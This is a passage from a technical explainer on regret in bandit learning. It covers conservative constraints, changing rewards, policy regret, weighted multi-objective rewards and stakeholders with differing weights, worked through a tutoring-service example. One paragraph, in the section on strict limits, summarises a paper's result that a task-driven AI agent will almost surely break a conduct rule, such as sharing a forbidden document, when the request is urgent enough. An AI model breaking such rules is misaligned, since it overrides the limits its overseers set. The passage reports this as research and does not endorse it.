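√(K·T·L) + K·L / (α·μ₀)

where L grows only logarithmically with the horizon or more slowly. The first term is the usual regret of a UCB policy in the worst case, and the second is the price of the constraint. Halving α doubles the second term, but this term hardly grows with T, so its share of the total shrinks over a long run. The order of the bound is the same when the learner has to estimate μ₀ as it goes.

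Wu and colleagues also proved that regret of order K/(α·μ₀) is unavoidable in the worst case, even for a learner that has to meet the constraint only at the final round. The timing of the constraint still mattered in their simulation, which had a baseline of 0.5, one better arm at 0.6 and three worse ones at 0.4. Unbalanced MOSS, which had to meet the constraint only at the end, had clearly lower regret than Conservative UCB because it explored early, but it broke the constraint in the early rounds. Conservative UCB's regret eventually came close to that of ordinary UCB.

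The worst-case price overstates the cost when existing practice is already good. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, proved upper and lower bounds that match up to logarithmic factors, with an added regret of order

K·Δ₀ / (α·μ₀·(α·μ₀ + Δ₀))

This goes to zero as the baseline approaches the best arm, because rounds spent on a nearly optimal baseline add almost no regret. Wu and colleagues had found that saving the whole budget in advance did much worse than Conservative UCB, but their version saved enough to explore over the entire horizon. Yang and colleagues showed that a learner needs far less, since it stops drawing on the budget once it mostly plays good arms. If it knows μ₀ and Δ₀, saving first achieves the best possible rate.

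### Variants of the constraint

Most services can tell their users apart. *Conservative Contextual Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2025) extends conservative bandits to this case. The learner sees a description of each option before every choice, and the expected cost can depend non-linearly on that description. Because the paper works with costs, the constraint becomes an upper limit. At every round, the learner's cumulative expected cost must be at most (1 + α) times the baseline's.

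A neural network predicts the cost of each option, and the learner picks options at random, giving lower probabilities to those with higher predicted costs. Before acting, the learner adds up its predicted costs, the known costs of the rounds in which it followed the baseline, and an allowance for prediction error. If the sum is over the limit, it follows the baseline instead. The regret is of order √(KT) + K/α, ignoring logarithmic factors and terms for the baseline's quality. A second algorithm replaces T in the first term with the total cost of the optimal policy, which may be much smaller.

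Deb and colleagues tested both algorithms on classification datasets, where choosing the right class gave a loss of 0.01 and choosing a wrong one gave a loss of 1. Both had lower regret than an earlier conservative method that assumes linear losses, and both kept to the constraint, which versions without the safety check sometimes broke. The baseline was weak, though, because it always chose the same class. With ten equally common classes, its average loss is about 0.90 per round, the same as guessing at random. Exploration therefore adds almost no loss relative to this baseline, whereas two of the three possible replacements for the old fractions exercise are worse than the exercise itself.

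The learner also learns nothing about the alternatives in rounds when it uses the baseline. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) avoids this problem in systems that show a user two options and record which one the user prefers. Its constraint counts only the better option of each pair, so the learner can show the baseline next to an option it needs to learn about. In the paper's simulations, the constrained learners met the constraint in every round, with moderately more regret than the unconstrained versions, which broke it in early rounds in nearly all settings.

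A limit on the running total still allows a bad result for an individual. *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) is stricter and requires the expected reward in every round to be at least (1 − α) times the baseline's. With α = 0.01, the tutoring service could never give anyone A or C, however large its budget. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026) loosens the limit on the running total by adding a reserve, a fixed deficit that is allowed from the start. A reserve of 4 points would let P begin its test at once. Its constraint applies to mean rewards, as in the main results of Wu and colleagues, so an unlucky run of actual scores can still fall below the floor.

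A percentage limit also allows a larger loss in a longer run. At α = 0.01, the service could be 57.5 points behind after 10,000 students and 5,750 behind after a million. Hu and colleagues limit the loss directly. Their algorithm, DUET, mixes a learner's choices with the baseline's and gives the learner more weight as evidence against the baseline grows. Its expected loss against the baseline grows only logarithmically with T, and its regret against the best fixed choice is of order √T up to logarithmic factors, even if an adversary sets the rewards. The guarantee requires a baseline that uses every arm some of the time. The old exercise doesn't meet this requirement, since a service that uses it for everyone gets no information about A, B or C.

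### When rewards change over time

Both the best fixed arm and existing practice can be misleading comparators if the environment changes. Suppose a new textbook arrives halfway through the year, after 5,000 students, and B drops from 0.60 to 0.55 while A rises from 0.55 to 0.60. C stays at 0.55 and the old exercise at 0.575. P has already committed to B, and its expected total is 5,710.

| Comparator | Comparator's total | P's shortfall |
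|---|---|---|
| Best fixed arm (A or B throughout) | 5,750 | 40 |
| Old exercise | 5,750 | 40 |
| Best arm at each moment | 6,000 | 290 |

P's regret against the best fixed arm is 40, exactly as it was without the change. But P now does worse than the old exercise, and it gives the last 5,000 students an inferior version. The shortfall of 290 is its dynamic regret, which compares the learner with the best arm in each round:

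dynamic regret = (sum over rounds of the highest mean in that round) − (expected total reward)

In *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014) assumed that the arms' mean rewards move by at most a total of V over the run, counting the largest movement of any arm at each step. With K arms and T steps, the best achievable worst-case dynamic regret is then of order (K·V)^(1/3) · T^(2/3), apart from a factor logarithmic in K. This grows faster than √T because the learner has to discard old results that may no longer apply, and so must keep exploring. If V grows in proportion to T, the regret does too, and no policy can guarantee that its average regret per step will approach zero.

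Small movements matter less if the same arm stays best. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić, 2022) obtains a rate of √(K·T·(S + 1)), up to logarithmic factors, where S is the number of times the best arm changes (1 in the textbook example). The method doesn't need S as an input. *Bridging Adversarial and Nonstationary Multi-armed Bandit* (2022) uses a comparator between the two extremes, which may switch arms only a limited number of times, so the learner isn't compared with an ideal that follows every fluctuation.

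### When rewards depend on past choices

Dynamic regret still assumes that the learner's choices don't affect the rewards available later. Suppose instead that one student takes 101 lessons, and the service chooses either a shortcut method or a full explanation for each. The student scores 0.50 in the first lesson either way. In each later lesson, the student scores 0.70 if the first lesson used a full explanation and 0.50 if it used the shortcut, regardless of the later choices.

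A learner that starts with the shortcut collects 50.5 points. Ordinary regret asks what another choice would have earned in each round given everything that had happened before. The answer is always the same score, so the regret is zero. But giving full explanations from the start would have earned 70.5. The difference of 20 is the policy regret, in which the comparator has its own history:

policy regret = (total reward of the best fixed action, played from the first round) − (learner's expected total reward)

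The lessons follow a construction that Arora and colleagues used to prove that no learner can guarantee policy regret that grows more slowly than T if early choices can affect rewards forever. They also observed that a learner can achieve low ordinary regret by making every alternative look bad. For example, if some action causes all rewards to be zero in the next round, a learner that repeats it has almost no regret.

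A learner can do better if only its last few choices affect the reward. Arora and colleagues have the learner repeat each action for a block of rounds and use the block's average result, which mostly reflects the repeated action rather than earlier ones. With this change, an algorithm with ordinary regret of order √T has policy regret of order T^(2/3).

Rewards may also grow as the learner invests in an option. Lindner, Heidari and Krause (2021), in *Addressing the Long-term Impact of ML Decisions via Policy Regret*, give the example of a city that funds several communities, some of which need sustained funding before they show high returns. In their simulations, standard bandit algorithms kept funding an option with high immediate returns and missed one that would have become better. Until the results show otherwise, their own algorithm assumes each option's recent growth will continue.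 They proved that its policy regret grows more slowly than the horizon if the returns contain no noise and rise at a diminishing rate, even if they fall after a peak.

If the service had always used full explanations, the learner's true gain over existing practice would be −20. The service would miss this loss if it tested full explanations only on later lessons of students who had begun with the shortcut, because those students would score 0.50 with either method. To measure this loss, the service would have to assign separate students to full explanations from their first lesson.

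## What does regret measure when the reward is a weighted sum?

The quiz in the tutoring example has two halves, one on calculation and one on word problems. The service marks each half from 0 to 1, and the scores used so far are averages of the two. The separate means for the two halves show how different the exercises are.

| Exercise | Calculation | Word problems | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
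| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Old exercise | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.575 |

A and C both have a gap of 0.05, but students who do A learn to calculate and students who do C learn to solve word problems.

Each half of the quiz is an objective, one of several outcomes that the service measures for each decision. Scalarization combines several objectives into one number, usually a weighted sum with nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Here both weights are 0.5. Scalarized regret is cumulative regret computed on the combined number.

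### Losses on each objective

Let b be the arm with the highest weighted mean and μ_j(a) the mean of arm a on objective j. The gap of arm a is then the weighted sum of the differences μ_j(b) − μ_j(a), which is how Drugan and Nowe, in *Designing multi-objective multi-armed bandits algorithms*, write the regret of a single pull. Multiplying each arm's gap by its expected number of pulls, adding up the arms and grouping the terms by objective gives

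R_w(T) = w₁·L₁ + w₂·L₂ + … + w_D·L_D

L_j = T·μ_j(b) − (the policy's expected total on objective j)

Scalarized regret is therefore the weighted sum of the losses on the D objectives. This sum is never negative, because b has the highest weighted mean, but the loss on a single objective can be, because b need not be the best arm on every objective. In the tutoring example, B is not the best arm on either objective.

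| Policy | Calculation total | Word-problem total | Loss on calculation | Loss on word problems | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 6,000 | 6,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P | 5,960 | 5,960 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Q | 6,480 | 5,360 | −480 | 640 | 80 |
| Old exercise | 7,000 | 4,500 | −1,000 | 1,500 | 250 |

Q's regret of 80 is half of 640 minus half of 480. If Q had tested C on 1,600 students instead of A, the losses on the two objectives would be swapped and the regret would still be 80. It would also be 80 if 800 students got A and 800 got C, with a loss of 80 on each objective. So the calculation total could be anywhere from 5,360 to 6,480 with the same regret.

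The gain over existing practice can be split in the same way. P beats the old exercise by 210 overall, but it loses 1,040 on calculation and gains 1,460 on word problems. Once P has settled on B, it falls another 0.1 behind on calculation with every student, so it never catches up on that objective. A conservative constraint on the overall score does not prevent this. If P first gave the old exercise to 540 students, its overall total would never be more than 1% below the old exercise's, but it would still finish 986 points, or 14%, behind on calculation.

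If a point on calculation is worth a point on word problems, the figure of 210 correctly measures how much P has improved the service. But a school that cares mostly about calculation could not tell from the 210 that P had made things worse for it. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes the same difficulty with a robot that has broken a vase. Asked why it didn't swerve, a robot with a single reward can report only that swerving had a value 3.451 lower. With separate objectives, it could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%. Its owner could then dispute either the estimate of the risk or the importance the robot gave it.

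*Stochastic Multi-Objective Multi-Armed Bandits* (Davoodi and Maghsudi, 2025) uses a stricter measure. A policy's regret against a given arm is at most R only if its loss is at most R on every objective, so a gain on one objective cannot offset a loss on another. By this measure, P's regret against B is still 40, but Q's is 640. Q's regret is therefore 16 times P's, whereas its scalarized regret is twice P's.

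### Units and noise

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) defines a weight as the amount that one unit of an objective contributes to the total value. In its example of a mine that produces several minerals, the weights correspond to the prices per kilo. If the mine started recording one mineral in grams, the price for that mineral would have to be per gram too.

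Giving two outcomes equal weights has no definite meaning until their units are fixed. Suppose the service starts marking word problems out of 2 and leaves both weights at 0.5. The overall means become 0.65 for A, 0.90 for B and 1.00 for C, so C is now the best arm, although neither the exercises nor the students have changed. Any increase of more than a third in the word-problem scale would have this effect. P would find C and give it to 9,200 students, and the calculation total would fall from 5,960 to 2,440. P's regret would be 180 on the new scale but 480 on the old one. To keep B in first place, the service could change the weights to 2/3 for calculation and 1/3 for word problems.

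The mistake is easy to spot with two halves of a quiz, but harder to spot when the objectives have no common unit, as with learning and cost. A common remedy is to rescale every objective to run from 0 to 1, but this also sets an exchange rate, because equal weights then make the full range of one objective worth as much as the full range of another. *UCB-min* (Izri, Groz and Maniu, 2026) adds that rescaling is often impractical for a learner that is already running, because the range of the rewards isn't known in advance and quantities such as time, energy and cost have no fixed maximum.

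The weights also determine how noisy the reward is. With two objectives whose standard deviations are σ₁ and σ₂ and whose correlation is ρ, the variance of the weighted sum is

w₁²·σ₁² + w₂²·σ₂² + 2·w₁·w₂·ρ·σ₁·σ₂

If scores on each half of the quiz have a standard deviation of 0.2, their average has a standard deviation of 0.2 when the scores are perfectly correlated, 0.14 when they are uncorrelated, and zero when every gain on one half comes with an equal loss on the other. The correlation can differ from one exercise to the next, so some arms may be much noisier than others after scalarization.

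This matters because learning policies handle noise differently. UCB1 gives an arm a bonus that depends only on the number of rounds t and the number of pulls n. A related policy, UCB-V, estimates the variance s² of each arm's rewards, and for rewards between 0 and 1 its bonus is

√(2.4·s²·ln t / n) + 3.6·ln t / n

After 10,000 students, an exercise with 1,000 pulls and a standard deviation of 0.15 gets a bonus of 0.136 from UCB1 and 0.055 from UCB-V, so UCB-V wastes fewer pulls on it. With only 50 pulls, UCB1 gives the smaller bonus, 0.61 compared with 0.76. Izri and colleagues propose UCB-min, which computes both bonuses for each arm in every round and uses the smaller. They prove that one version has regret no larger than the sum of the UCB1 and UCB-V bounds, up to a constant factor.

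In one simulation, the second objective was much noisier than the first. UCB1 had lower regret than a variance-based policy when the objectives were weighted 0.2 and 0.8, but higher regret when the weights were 0.8 and 0.2. A ranking of learning policies by scalarized regret may therefore hold only for the weights the researchers chose.

### Arms that no weights select

Drugan and Nowe show with a small example that trying all possible weights can still miss reasonable options. Their bandit has six arms and two objectives. Four of the arms are Pareto-optimal, which means that no other arm matches them on every objective and beats them on at least one. Their means are (0.55, 0.50), (0.53, 0.51), (0.52, 0.54) and (0.50, 0.57).

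Whatever the weights, the best arm is one of the two extremes, (0.55, 0.50) or (0.50, 0.57). The arm at (0.52, 0.54) comes closest to matching the best arm when the first weight is 7/12. Both extremes then have a weighted mean of 0.5292, and this arm has 0.5283. A policy that always played it would have a regret of at least 8 over 10,000 rounds under any weights. For the arm at (0.53, 0.51), the minimum is 75. Each play of either arm therefore adds regret, so a learner that minimizes scalarized regret will play both less and less.

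Excluding the middle arm, (0.52, 0.54), is a loss only if something besides the total reward on each objective matters. Suppose a policy plays (0.55, 0.50) in 40% of rounds and (0.50, 0.57) in the other 60%. Its average reward is (0.52, 0.542), so over 10,000 rounds it collects totals of 5,200 and 5,420. Always playing the middle arm gives 5,200 and 5,400, so the mixture is better if only the totals matter.

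If weighted sums miss an arm, some mixture of other arms does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. A mixture's weighted mean is the average of its arms' weighted means, so when a mixture beats an arm in this way, at least one arm in the mixture has a higher weighted mean than the beaten arm under any positive weights. Conversely, if no mixture beats an arm, some weights make that arm best. Elahi, Ghasemi and Kocaoglu (2026), in *Multi-Objective Causal Bandits*, therefore call an arm optimal only if no randomized choice among the others beats it in this way. Davoodi and Maghsudi use nearly the same test to define efficient Pareto-optimal arms. In their example, two arms have rewards of (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a third gives a small positive amount on both objectives. No single arm beats the third, but alternating between the first two gives an average of one half on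 each objective.

In the tutoring example, B passes the test because an even mixture of A and C scores only 0.55 on each half. The old exercise fails the test. No single exercise beats it on both halves, but giving A to a third of students and B to the rest would, with averages of 0.70 on calculation and 0.467 on word problems.

Some people have good reasons to prefer a middle option that is not optimal under any weights. Roijers and colleagues imagine a mine owner choosing among three possible sites. Two are each rich in a different mineral, and the third has a little of both. The third site is never the most valuable, whatever the minerals' prices, but the owner may prefer it because it partly satisfies clients with different interests. Representing such a preference requires a scalarization other than a weighted sum.

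A common choice is Chebyshev scalarization, which scores an arm by its weakest objective. In the form that Drugan and Nowe use, the score is the smallest of the values

w_j · (μ_j(a) − z_j)

where z is a reference point that every Pareto-optimal arm exceeds on every objective. With z at (0.495, 0.495) and equal weights, the arm at (0.52, 0.54) scores 0.0125, (0.53, 0.51) scores 0.0075, and both extremes score 0.0025. The arm that no weighted sum would select is now clearly the best, and other weights make each of the remaining three best in turn.

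However, the weights no longer set a fixed rate for trading one objective against another. Lowering the first weight from 0.5 to 0.3 selects (0.53, 0.51), which is better on the first objective, because a smaller weight makes that objective more likely to be the weakest after weighting. Moving the reference point to (0.49, 0.40) also changes the choice, making (0.55, 0.50) the best arm at equal weights. Chebyshev regret, the difference between the best score and the score of the chosen arm, does not split into a weighted sum of losses on each objective.

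### Totals, whole runs and single decisions

The 40/60 mixture does well because gains in some rounds make up for losses in others, which doesn't help someone who receives only one decision. Suppose the arms in Drugan and Nowe's example are treatments, every patient gets exactly the mean result of the treatment they receive, and patients judge a result by the lower of its two numbers. The middle treatment gives every patient 0.52. The mixture gives every patient 0.50, even though the lower number in the mixture's average result is also 0.52.

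Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning, which studies sequences of decisions with several rewards, distinguish the utility of the average outcome from the average utility of the outcomes. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a daily commuter, who may want time, cost and comfort to balance out over many trips or to be well balanced on every trip, and who needs a different plan for each aim. *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024) reports that Roijers and colleagues recommend the utility of the average when people will use a policy many times and its rewards accumulate. In *It's a matter of timescale* (2026), Mertens, Alegre and colleagues describe a patient who goes through a treatment once and so cares about the expected utility of that one outcome.

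Mertens and colleagues also discuss a third method, which applies the utility function to each decision and adds up the results. All three methods select the same policy if utility is a weighted sum, but they can select different policies if it is not.

The next table shows this for the tutoring service, with utility equal to the lower of the two scores. It adds a policy that alternates between A and C, and one that chooses A or C by coin toss at the start of the year and uses it for everyone. Each figure is the shortfall from always using B, assuming every student scores the mean for the exercise.

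| Policy | Equal-weight regret | Utility of totals averaged over many years | Average utility of each year's totals | Utility of each student's scores, added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 40 | 40 | 320 |
| Q | 80 | 640 | 640 | 640 |
| Old exercise | 250 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| A and C alternately | 500 | 500 | 500 | 4,000 |
| A or C for the whole year, by coin toss | 500 | 500 | 4,000 | 4,000 |

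The equal-weight regret is the same for the last two policies, and it would stay the same at every level. Judged by the lower of the two skill scores, alternating does well when scores are totalled across students, because the half who are strong in calculation make up for the half who are weak in it. Each student still scores 0.2 on one of the two skills. The coin toss does equally well only when the totals are averaged over many years, because in any one year they are 9,000 and 2,000.

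A learning policy can produce such years without a coin. If B did not exist, A and C would tie at 0.55, and every policy would have zero scalarized regret. Chen and Lu's runs of Thompson sampling on two identical arms divided the pulls in almost every possible proportion. If the overall scores of A and C had the same distribution, a learner that saw only those scores could not tell the exercises apart. One year might then end with strong calculation and weak word problems and the next with the reverse, and both years would have zero regret.

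The assumption that every student scores the mean also matters. Suppose each objective in Drugan and Nowe's example is a pass or a fail, the two results are independent, and a patient benefits only if both are passes. The chance of that is 0.281 for the arm at (0.52, 0.54) but 0.285 for the one at (0.50, 0.57), so an extreme arm is best for a single patient. The means on each objective are not enough to identify the best arm, because the utility of a single outcome depends on how the results vary together.

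A definition of regret can also mix averages with individual outcomes. Shi (2026), in *Probe-then-Commit Multi-Objective Bandits*, subtracts the scalarized value of each round's actual outcome from the scalarized value of the best arm's mean. With a weighted sum, the noise averages out. But suppose the utility is the lower of the two scores, and students given B pass each half with probability 0.6, independently of the other half. The lower of the two means is 0.6, while the lower result averages only 0.36. A service that gave B to everyone, without seeing any outcomes before choosing, would then have an average regret of 0.24 per student, or 2,400 over the year, even though B is the best arm.

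If each student's result is what matters, the service can avoid this by using the utility of each result as the reward. This gives an ordinary bandit problem with one reward per round, and regret is again the sum of each arm's gap times its expected number of pulls. If the year's totals matter and the utility is not a weighted sum, there is no such formula, because the harm done by one more pull of A depends on how often the service has used C.

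Mertens and colleagues describe a company that assigns three workers to tasks involving toxic substances. A high dose in one day, a moderate total over a month, or a low average dose over years can each harm a worker. They argue that a responsible employer has to limit all three, and that existing methods optimize for only one.

### Strict limits

A school may set a minimum for one objective that no gain in another can offset. Suppose it requires every exercise the service uses to average at least 0.5 on word problems. With equal weights, the best exercise is B, which happens to meet the requirement. Now suppose the service adds a fourth exercise with means of 1.00 and 0.35. Its overall score of 0.675 is higher than B's 0.60, so a policy that minimizes regret will switch to it, even though its 0.35 on word problems breaks the rule.

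Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. The new exercise remains the best until the weight on calculation drops below about 0.41, and then C becomes the best, though it scores only 0.20 on calculation. No weights make B the best, but we can select it with a constraint, by choosing the exercise with the highest overall score among those that score at least 0.5 on word problems.

Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, prove a more general result about AI agents that have to complete tasks while following rules of conduct. In their model, the agent either completes the task or follows the rule, and its probability of completing the task depends on a fixed weighted difference between the stakes of the two. If the task has any positive weight, this probability approaches 1 as the task becomes more valuable, even when people never approve of breaking the rule. An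 assistant that should never share a certain document will therefore almost certainly share it if the request is urgent enough. A weight of zero prevents this, but the agent then completes the task at most half the time, even when people usually want it to.

The proof works only if the stakes have no upper limit, but quiz scores can't exceed 1. The service could therefore enforce the school's rule by subtracting a large fixed penalty from the reward for any exercise that scores below 0.5 on word problems. The reward would then no longer be a weighted sum, because the penalty applies only below a threshold.

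Roijers and colleagues call constraints "fundamentally different" from ordinary objectives, because a policy that violates them ranks below every policy that meets them, however well it does otherwise. With a constraint on averages, the best solution may also be a mixture. Suppose the service wants the highest word-problem score it can get without falling below the old exercise on calculation. Among the original exercises and the old one, the best single choice is the old one. Giving A to a third of students and B to the rest keeps the calculation total at 7,000 and raises the word-problem total from 4,500 to 4,667. This plan has a scalarized regret of 167, about four times P's, even though it loses no calculation points compared with the old exercise and P loses 1,040.

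Fixed weights cannot select that mixture. If the weight on calculation is above 4/7, A is better than B for everyone. If it is slightly below, B is better for everyone, and at exactly 4/7 all mixtures of the two are equally good. Elahi and colleagues therefore designed an algorithm that chooses the proportions directly and treats the constraint separately. They proved that both its regret and its total violation of the constraint grow more slowly than the horizon, so the average violation approaches zero, but the algorithm may break the limit while still learning. The limit also applies only to the average. Under the mixed plan, two thirds of the students would get B, which has a lower mean on calculation than the old exercise.

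Another way to rule out unwanted trades is a lexicographic order, in which the learner maximizes the most important objective first and uses the next one only to break ties. A weight close to 1 on the most important objective does not guarantee this order. With a weight of 0.99 on calculation, an exercise with means of 0.895 and 1 beats one with means of 0.900 and 0, though a lexicographic order would rank it second. In *Multi-objective Contextual Multi-armed Bandit with a Dominant Objective* (Tekin and Turğay, 2017), the learner follows such an order and has a separate regret for each objective, and both regrets grow more slowly than the horizon. The learner can achieve slower growth in a different measure, Pareto regret, but its loss on the less important objective may then grow in proportion to the horizon.

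Lexicographic orders are often too strict. If calculation came first, the tutoring service would have to use A, whose word-problem mean is only 0.20, and reject any exercise with even slightly lower calculation scores. A constraint requires only a minimum, but it can be just as harmful if set in the wrong place. Brennan and colleagues find that a hard prohibition can prevent a violation that no later success would make up for. The same prohibition can do harm if it is mistaken, because an agent that never takes the forbidden action cannot adapt when experience shows that the action was acceptable.

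## What if stakeholders would choose different weights?

The tutoring service gives each half of its quiz a weight of 0.5, but its stakeholders, the people affected by its decisions, may weight these objectives differently. Suppose two stakeholders, Ana and Ben, run schools that use the service. Ana would give calculation a weight of 0.8 and word problems 0.2, and Ben would do the reverse.

With Ana's weights, A is worth 0.76, B 0.60 and C 0.34. With Ben's, C is worth 0.76, B 0.60 and A 0.34. The best exercise is therefore A for Ana and C for Ben, and neither would choose B.

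### Personal regrets

A stakeholder's personal regret is the scalarized regret computed with their own weights. The table shows it for the year's 10,000 students, along with the gain over the old exercise. Ben's weights are in the top row and Ana's are in the bottom row.

| Weight on calculation | Best exercise | Regret of P | Regret of Q | P's gain over the old exercise | Q's gain over the old exercise |
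|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (Ben) | C | 1,640 | 2,016 | 960 | 584 |
| 0.50 (the service) | B | 40 | 80 | 210 | 170 |
| 0.55 | B | 40 | 24 | 85 | 101 |
| 0.60 | A | 240 | 168 | −40 | 32 |
| 0.80 (Ana) | A | 1,640 | 1,344 | −540 | −244 |

The service would report regrets of 40 for P and 80 for Q and conclude that P is better. Ana would rank Q first, and she and Ben both have personal regrets of well over 1,000 under either policy. Ana's regret of 1,344 under Q comes entirely from the 8,400 students who get B. She has none for the 1,600 who get A, although the service counts those assignments as mistakes.

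Ana would also have preferred the old exercise. Compared with existing practice, P leaves her 540 worse off and Ben 960 better off. The service reports the average, a gain of 210.

More data would not help, because P has already found the best exercise under the weights it was given. If the service ran P for a million students, the reported regret would still be 40, but Ana's would be about 160,000.

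A much smaller disagreement can reverse the ranking. P collects 5,960 points on each half of the quiz, so its weighted total is the same whatever the weights. Q collects more on calculation than on word problems, and it overtakes P once the weight on calculation exceeds about 0.536. A stakeholder who gives calculation a weight of 0.55 agrees with the service that B is the best exercise but still prefers Q. For that person, the gap between A and B is only 0.015, while the gap between C and B is 0.085, and only P gives C to anyone.

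### The cost of wrong weights

Suppose a learner uses weights w and settles on arm b, which is best for those weights. A stakeholder has weights v and would choose arm a. Write μ(a) for the list of arm a's means on the objectives, and let a dot mean "multiply objective by objective and add up". The stakeholder's loss per round is then

v · (μ(a) − μ(b)) = (v − w) · (μ(a) − μ(b)) + w · (μ(a) − μ(b))

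The last term is never positive, because no arm beats b under the weights w. The term before it cannot exceed the total difference in weights times the largest difference between the arms, so

loss per round ≤ (sum over objectives of |v_j − w_j|) × (largest |μ_j(a) − μ_j(b)|)

Ana's weights differ from the service's by 0.3 on each objective, or 0.6 in total. A and B differ by 0.30 on calculation and 0.40 on word problems. The bound is 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.24 per student, and her actual loss is 0.16. The bound exceeds her loss for two reasons. It applies the larger difference, 0.40, to both objectives, and using the actual difference on each gives 0.21. It also leaves out the 0.05 by which B beats A at equal weights, and subtracting that gives 0.16.

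The bound implies that choosing by the wrong weights causes little loss if the two people have similar weights or if the arms have similar means on every objective. There is no loss if both sets of weights select the same arm. B is best for any weight on calculation between 3/7 and 4/7 (about 0.43 to 0.57). Above that range, the loss from settling on B rises from zero by 0.007 per student for each additional 0.01 of weight, so it is only 0.02 at a weight of 0.60.

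If the service found an exercise that scored 0.95 on both halves, Ana and Ben would both choose it. They might still disagree about the learning policies, because they would put different values on the results of students who got A or C during the search. But the loss from settling on the wrong exercise, which otherwise grows with every student, would be gone.

### Learning each user's weights

A learner could instead find out what each person wants. *Provably Efficient Multi-Objective Bandit Algorithms Under Preference-Centric Customization* (Cao, Shi and Shroff, 2025) studies a bandit problem in which the learner tries to do this. Each user has an average weight for every objective, and the weights vary randomly around those averages from round to round. The reward is the weighted sum of the results. In the version with several users, the learner picks an arm for each user separately, and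 total regret is the sum of each user's regret against the arm that is best for that user.

An algorithm is preference-free if its choices don't depend on users' weights. If a problem has conflicting Pareto-optimal arms, any preference-free algorithm provably has linear regret for some users.

Two arms are enough to show the idea of the proof. One always gives a reward of (1, 0) and the other always gives (0, 1). A user who cares only about the first objective loses 1 each time the learner plays the (0, 1) arm, so the learner has to play (1, 0) in nearly every round to keep this user's regret from growing linearly. Because the learner ignores weights, it also plays (1, 0) in nearly every round for a user who cares only about the second objective, and that user loses 1 each time.

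The same conflict sets a minimum for Ana and Ben's combined regret. If a student gets B, Ana and Ben each lose 0.16, for a total of 0.32. If a student gets A or C, one of them loses 0.42 and the other loses nothing. Over 10,000 students, their combined regret is therefore at least 3,200, whatever the service learns about the exercises. It is 3,280 under P, so a better learning policy could reduce it by at most 80.

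The theorem guarantees only that some possible weights lead to linear regret. If every user's weight on calculation were between 3/7 and 4/7, the service could ignore the differences and give everyone B.

Cao and colleagues propose two algorithms that do take weights into account:

- **PRUCB-UP** is for users who reveal their weights after each round. It averages the weights each user has revealed and pools the results for each arm across users. Like UCB1, it adds a bonus to each arm's estimated rewards. The weights need no such bonus, because users reveal them whichever arm the learner plays. Regret grows logarithmically, and not knowing the weights at the start adds only an amount that doesn't grow with the horizon.
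- **PRUCB-HP** is for users who never state their weights. As in a hotel survey, they rate several aspects and then give an overall rating, and the algorithm infers the weights by regression. Its regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors.

When a user's hidden weights vary, good arms can reveal less about them than bad ones, because the variation affects the overall rating more when rewards are high. In one simulation, the true average weights were 0.5 and 0.5. Ordinary regression estimated them as 0.44 and 0.57 from 80 ratings of an arm with means of 0.2 on both objectives, and as 0.23 and 0.77 from 80 ratings of an arm with means of 0.8. PRUCB-HP therefore gives less influence to ratings that come with high rewards. It also adds a second bonus for arms that should help it estimate the weights.

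Cao and colleagues tested the algorithms in simulations of 5,000 rounds, averaged over ten trials. The larger test with hidden weights had 5 users, 25 arms and 8 objectives. In some tests each user had an average weight of 2.0 on one objective and 0.5 on all the others. Every preference-free algorithm, including a UCB policy with equal weights, had regret that grew linearly. PRUCB-UP did only slightly worse than a version that knew the average weights from the start.

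The equal-weight policy unsurprisingly failed, since the researchers judged it by weights it never used. A more informative result is that PRUCB-HP also had lower regret than OFUL, an existing algorithm that they adapted to estimate weights from overall ratings. However, the simulated users all valued outcomes by a weighted sum, so the tests don't measure how well the method works for people who value outcomes differently.

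### Asking users what they want

People often state their priorities without being asked, for example by requesting a "cheap and clean hotel". *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (Cao, Shi and Shroff, 2026) treats such a request as a ranking of the user's most important objectives. In the paper's model, the ranking is partly random, but objectives with higher weights tend to come first.

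A ranking of the objectives isn't enough to choose an arm. Ana would rank calculation above word problems, but so would someone who gives calculation a weight of 0.55, for whom B is best. Even a very large number of rankings would not be enough in this model, because adding the same amount to every weight leaves the probabilities of all rankings unchanged. Weights of (1, 0) and (5, 4) give the same probabilities, yet A is best for the first and B for the second. The researchers prove that a learner relying on rankings alone has linear regret for some users. Their proof would not work if weights had to sum to 1, as Ana's and Ben's do, because the same amount could not then be added to each.

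The MO-PQUCB algorithm uses the rankings to estimate how the weights differ from one another and the overall ratings to estimate their level. This lowers the regret bound from order √T · log T to √(T · log T) for each user.

The researchers tested it with data from two review sites. They used 10 users and 62 hotels from TripAdvisor, with ratings for six aspects such as cleanliness and location, and 14 users and 167 beers from BeerAdvocate, with ratings for four aspects. MO-PQUCB had the lowest regret on both, ahead of PRUCB. The researchers estimated each reviewer's weights from past ratings and then simulated 20,000 rounds of new ratings, so the users were only partly real.

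The researchers also had language models write hotel requests based on users' weights and then infer the priorities from those requests. The models could misread a request, so the researchers designed a version of MO-PQUCB that tolerates some wrong rankings. This version still had lower regret than the older methods when 20% of the rankings were corrupted. If about half or more of the rankings are corrupted, no method can reliably recover the weights from rankings alone.

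Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes each user's average weights stay the same throughout. Whether people's average weights are this stable is an empirical question.

### Where do weights come from?

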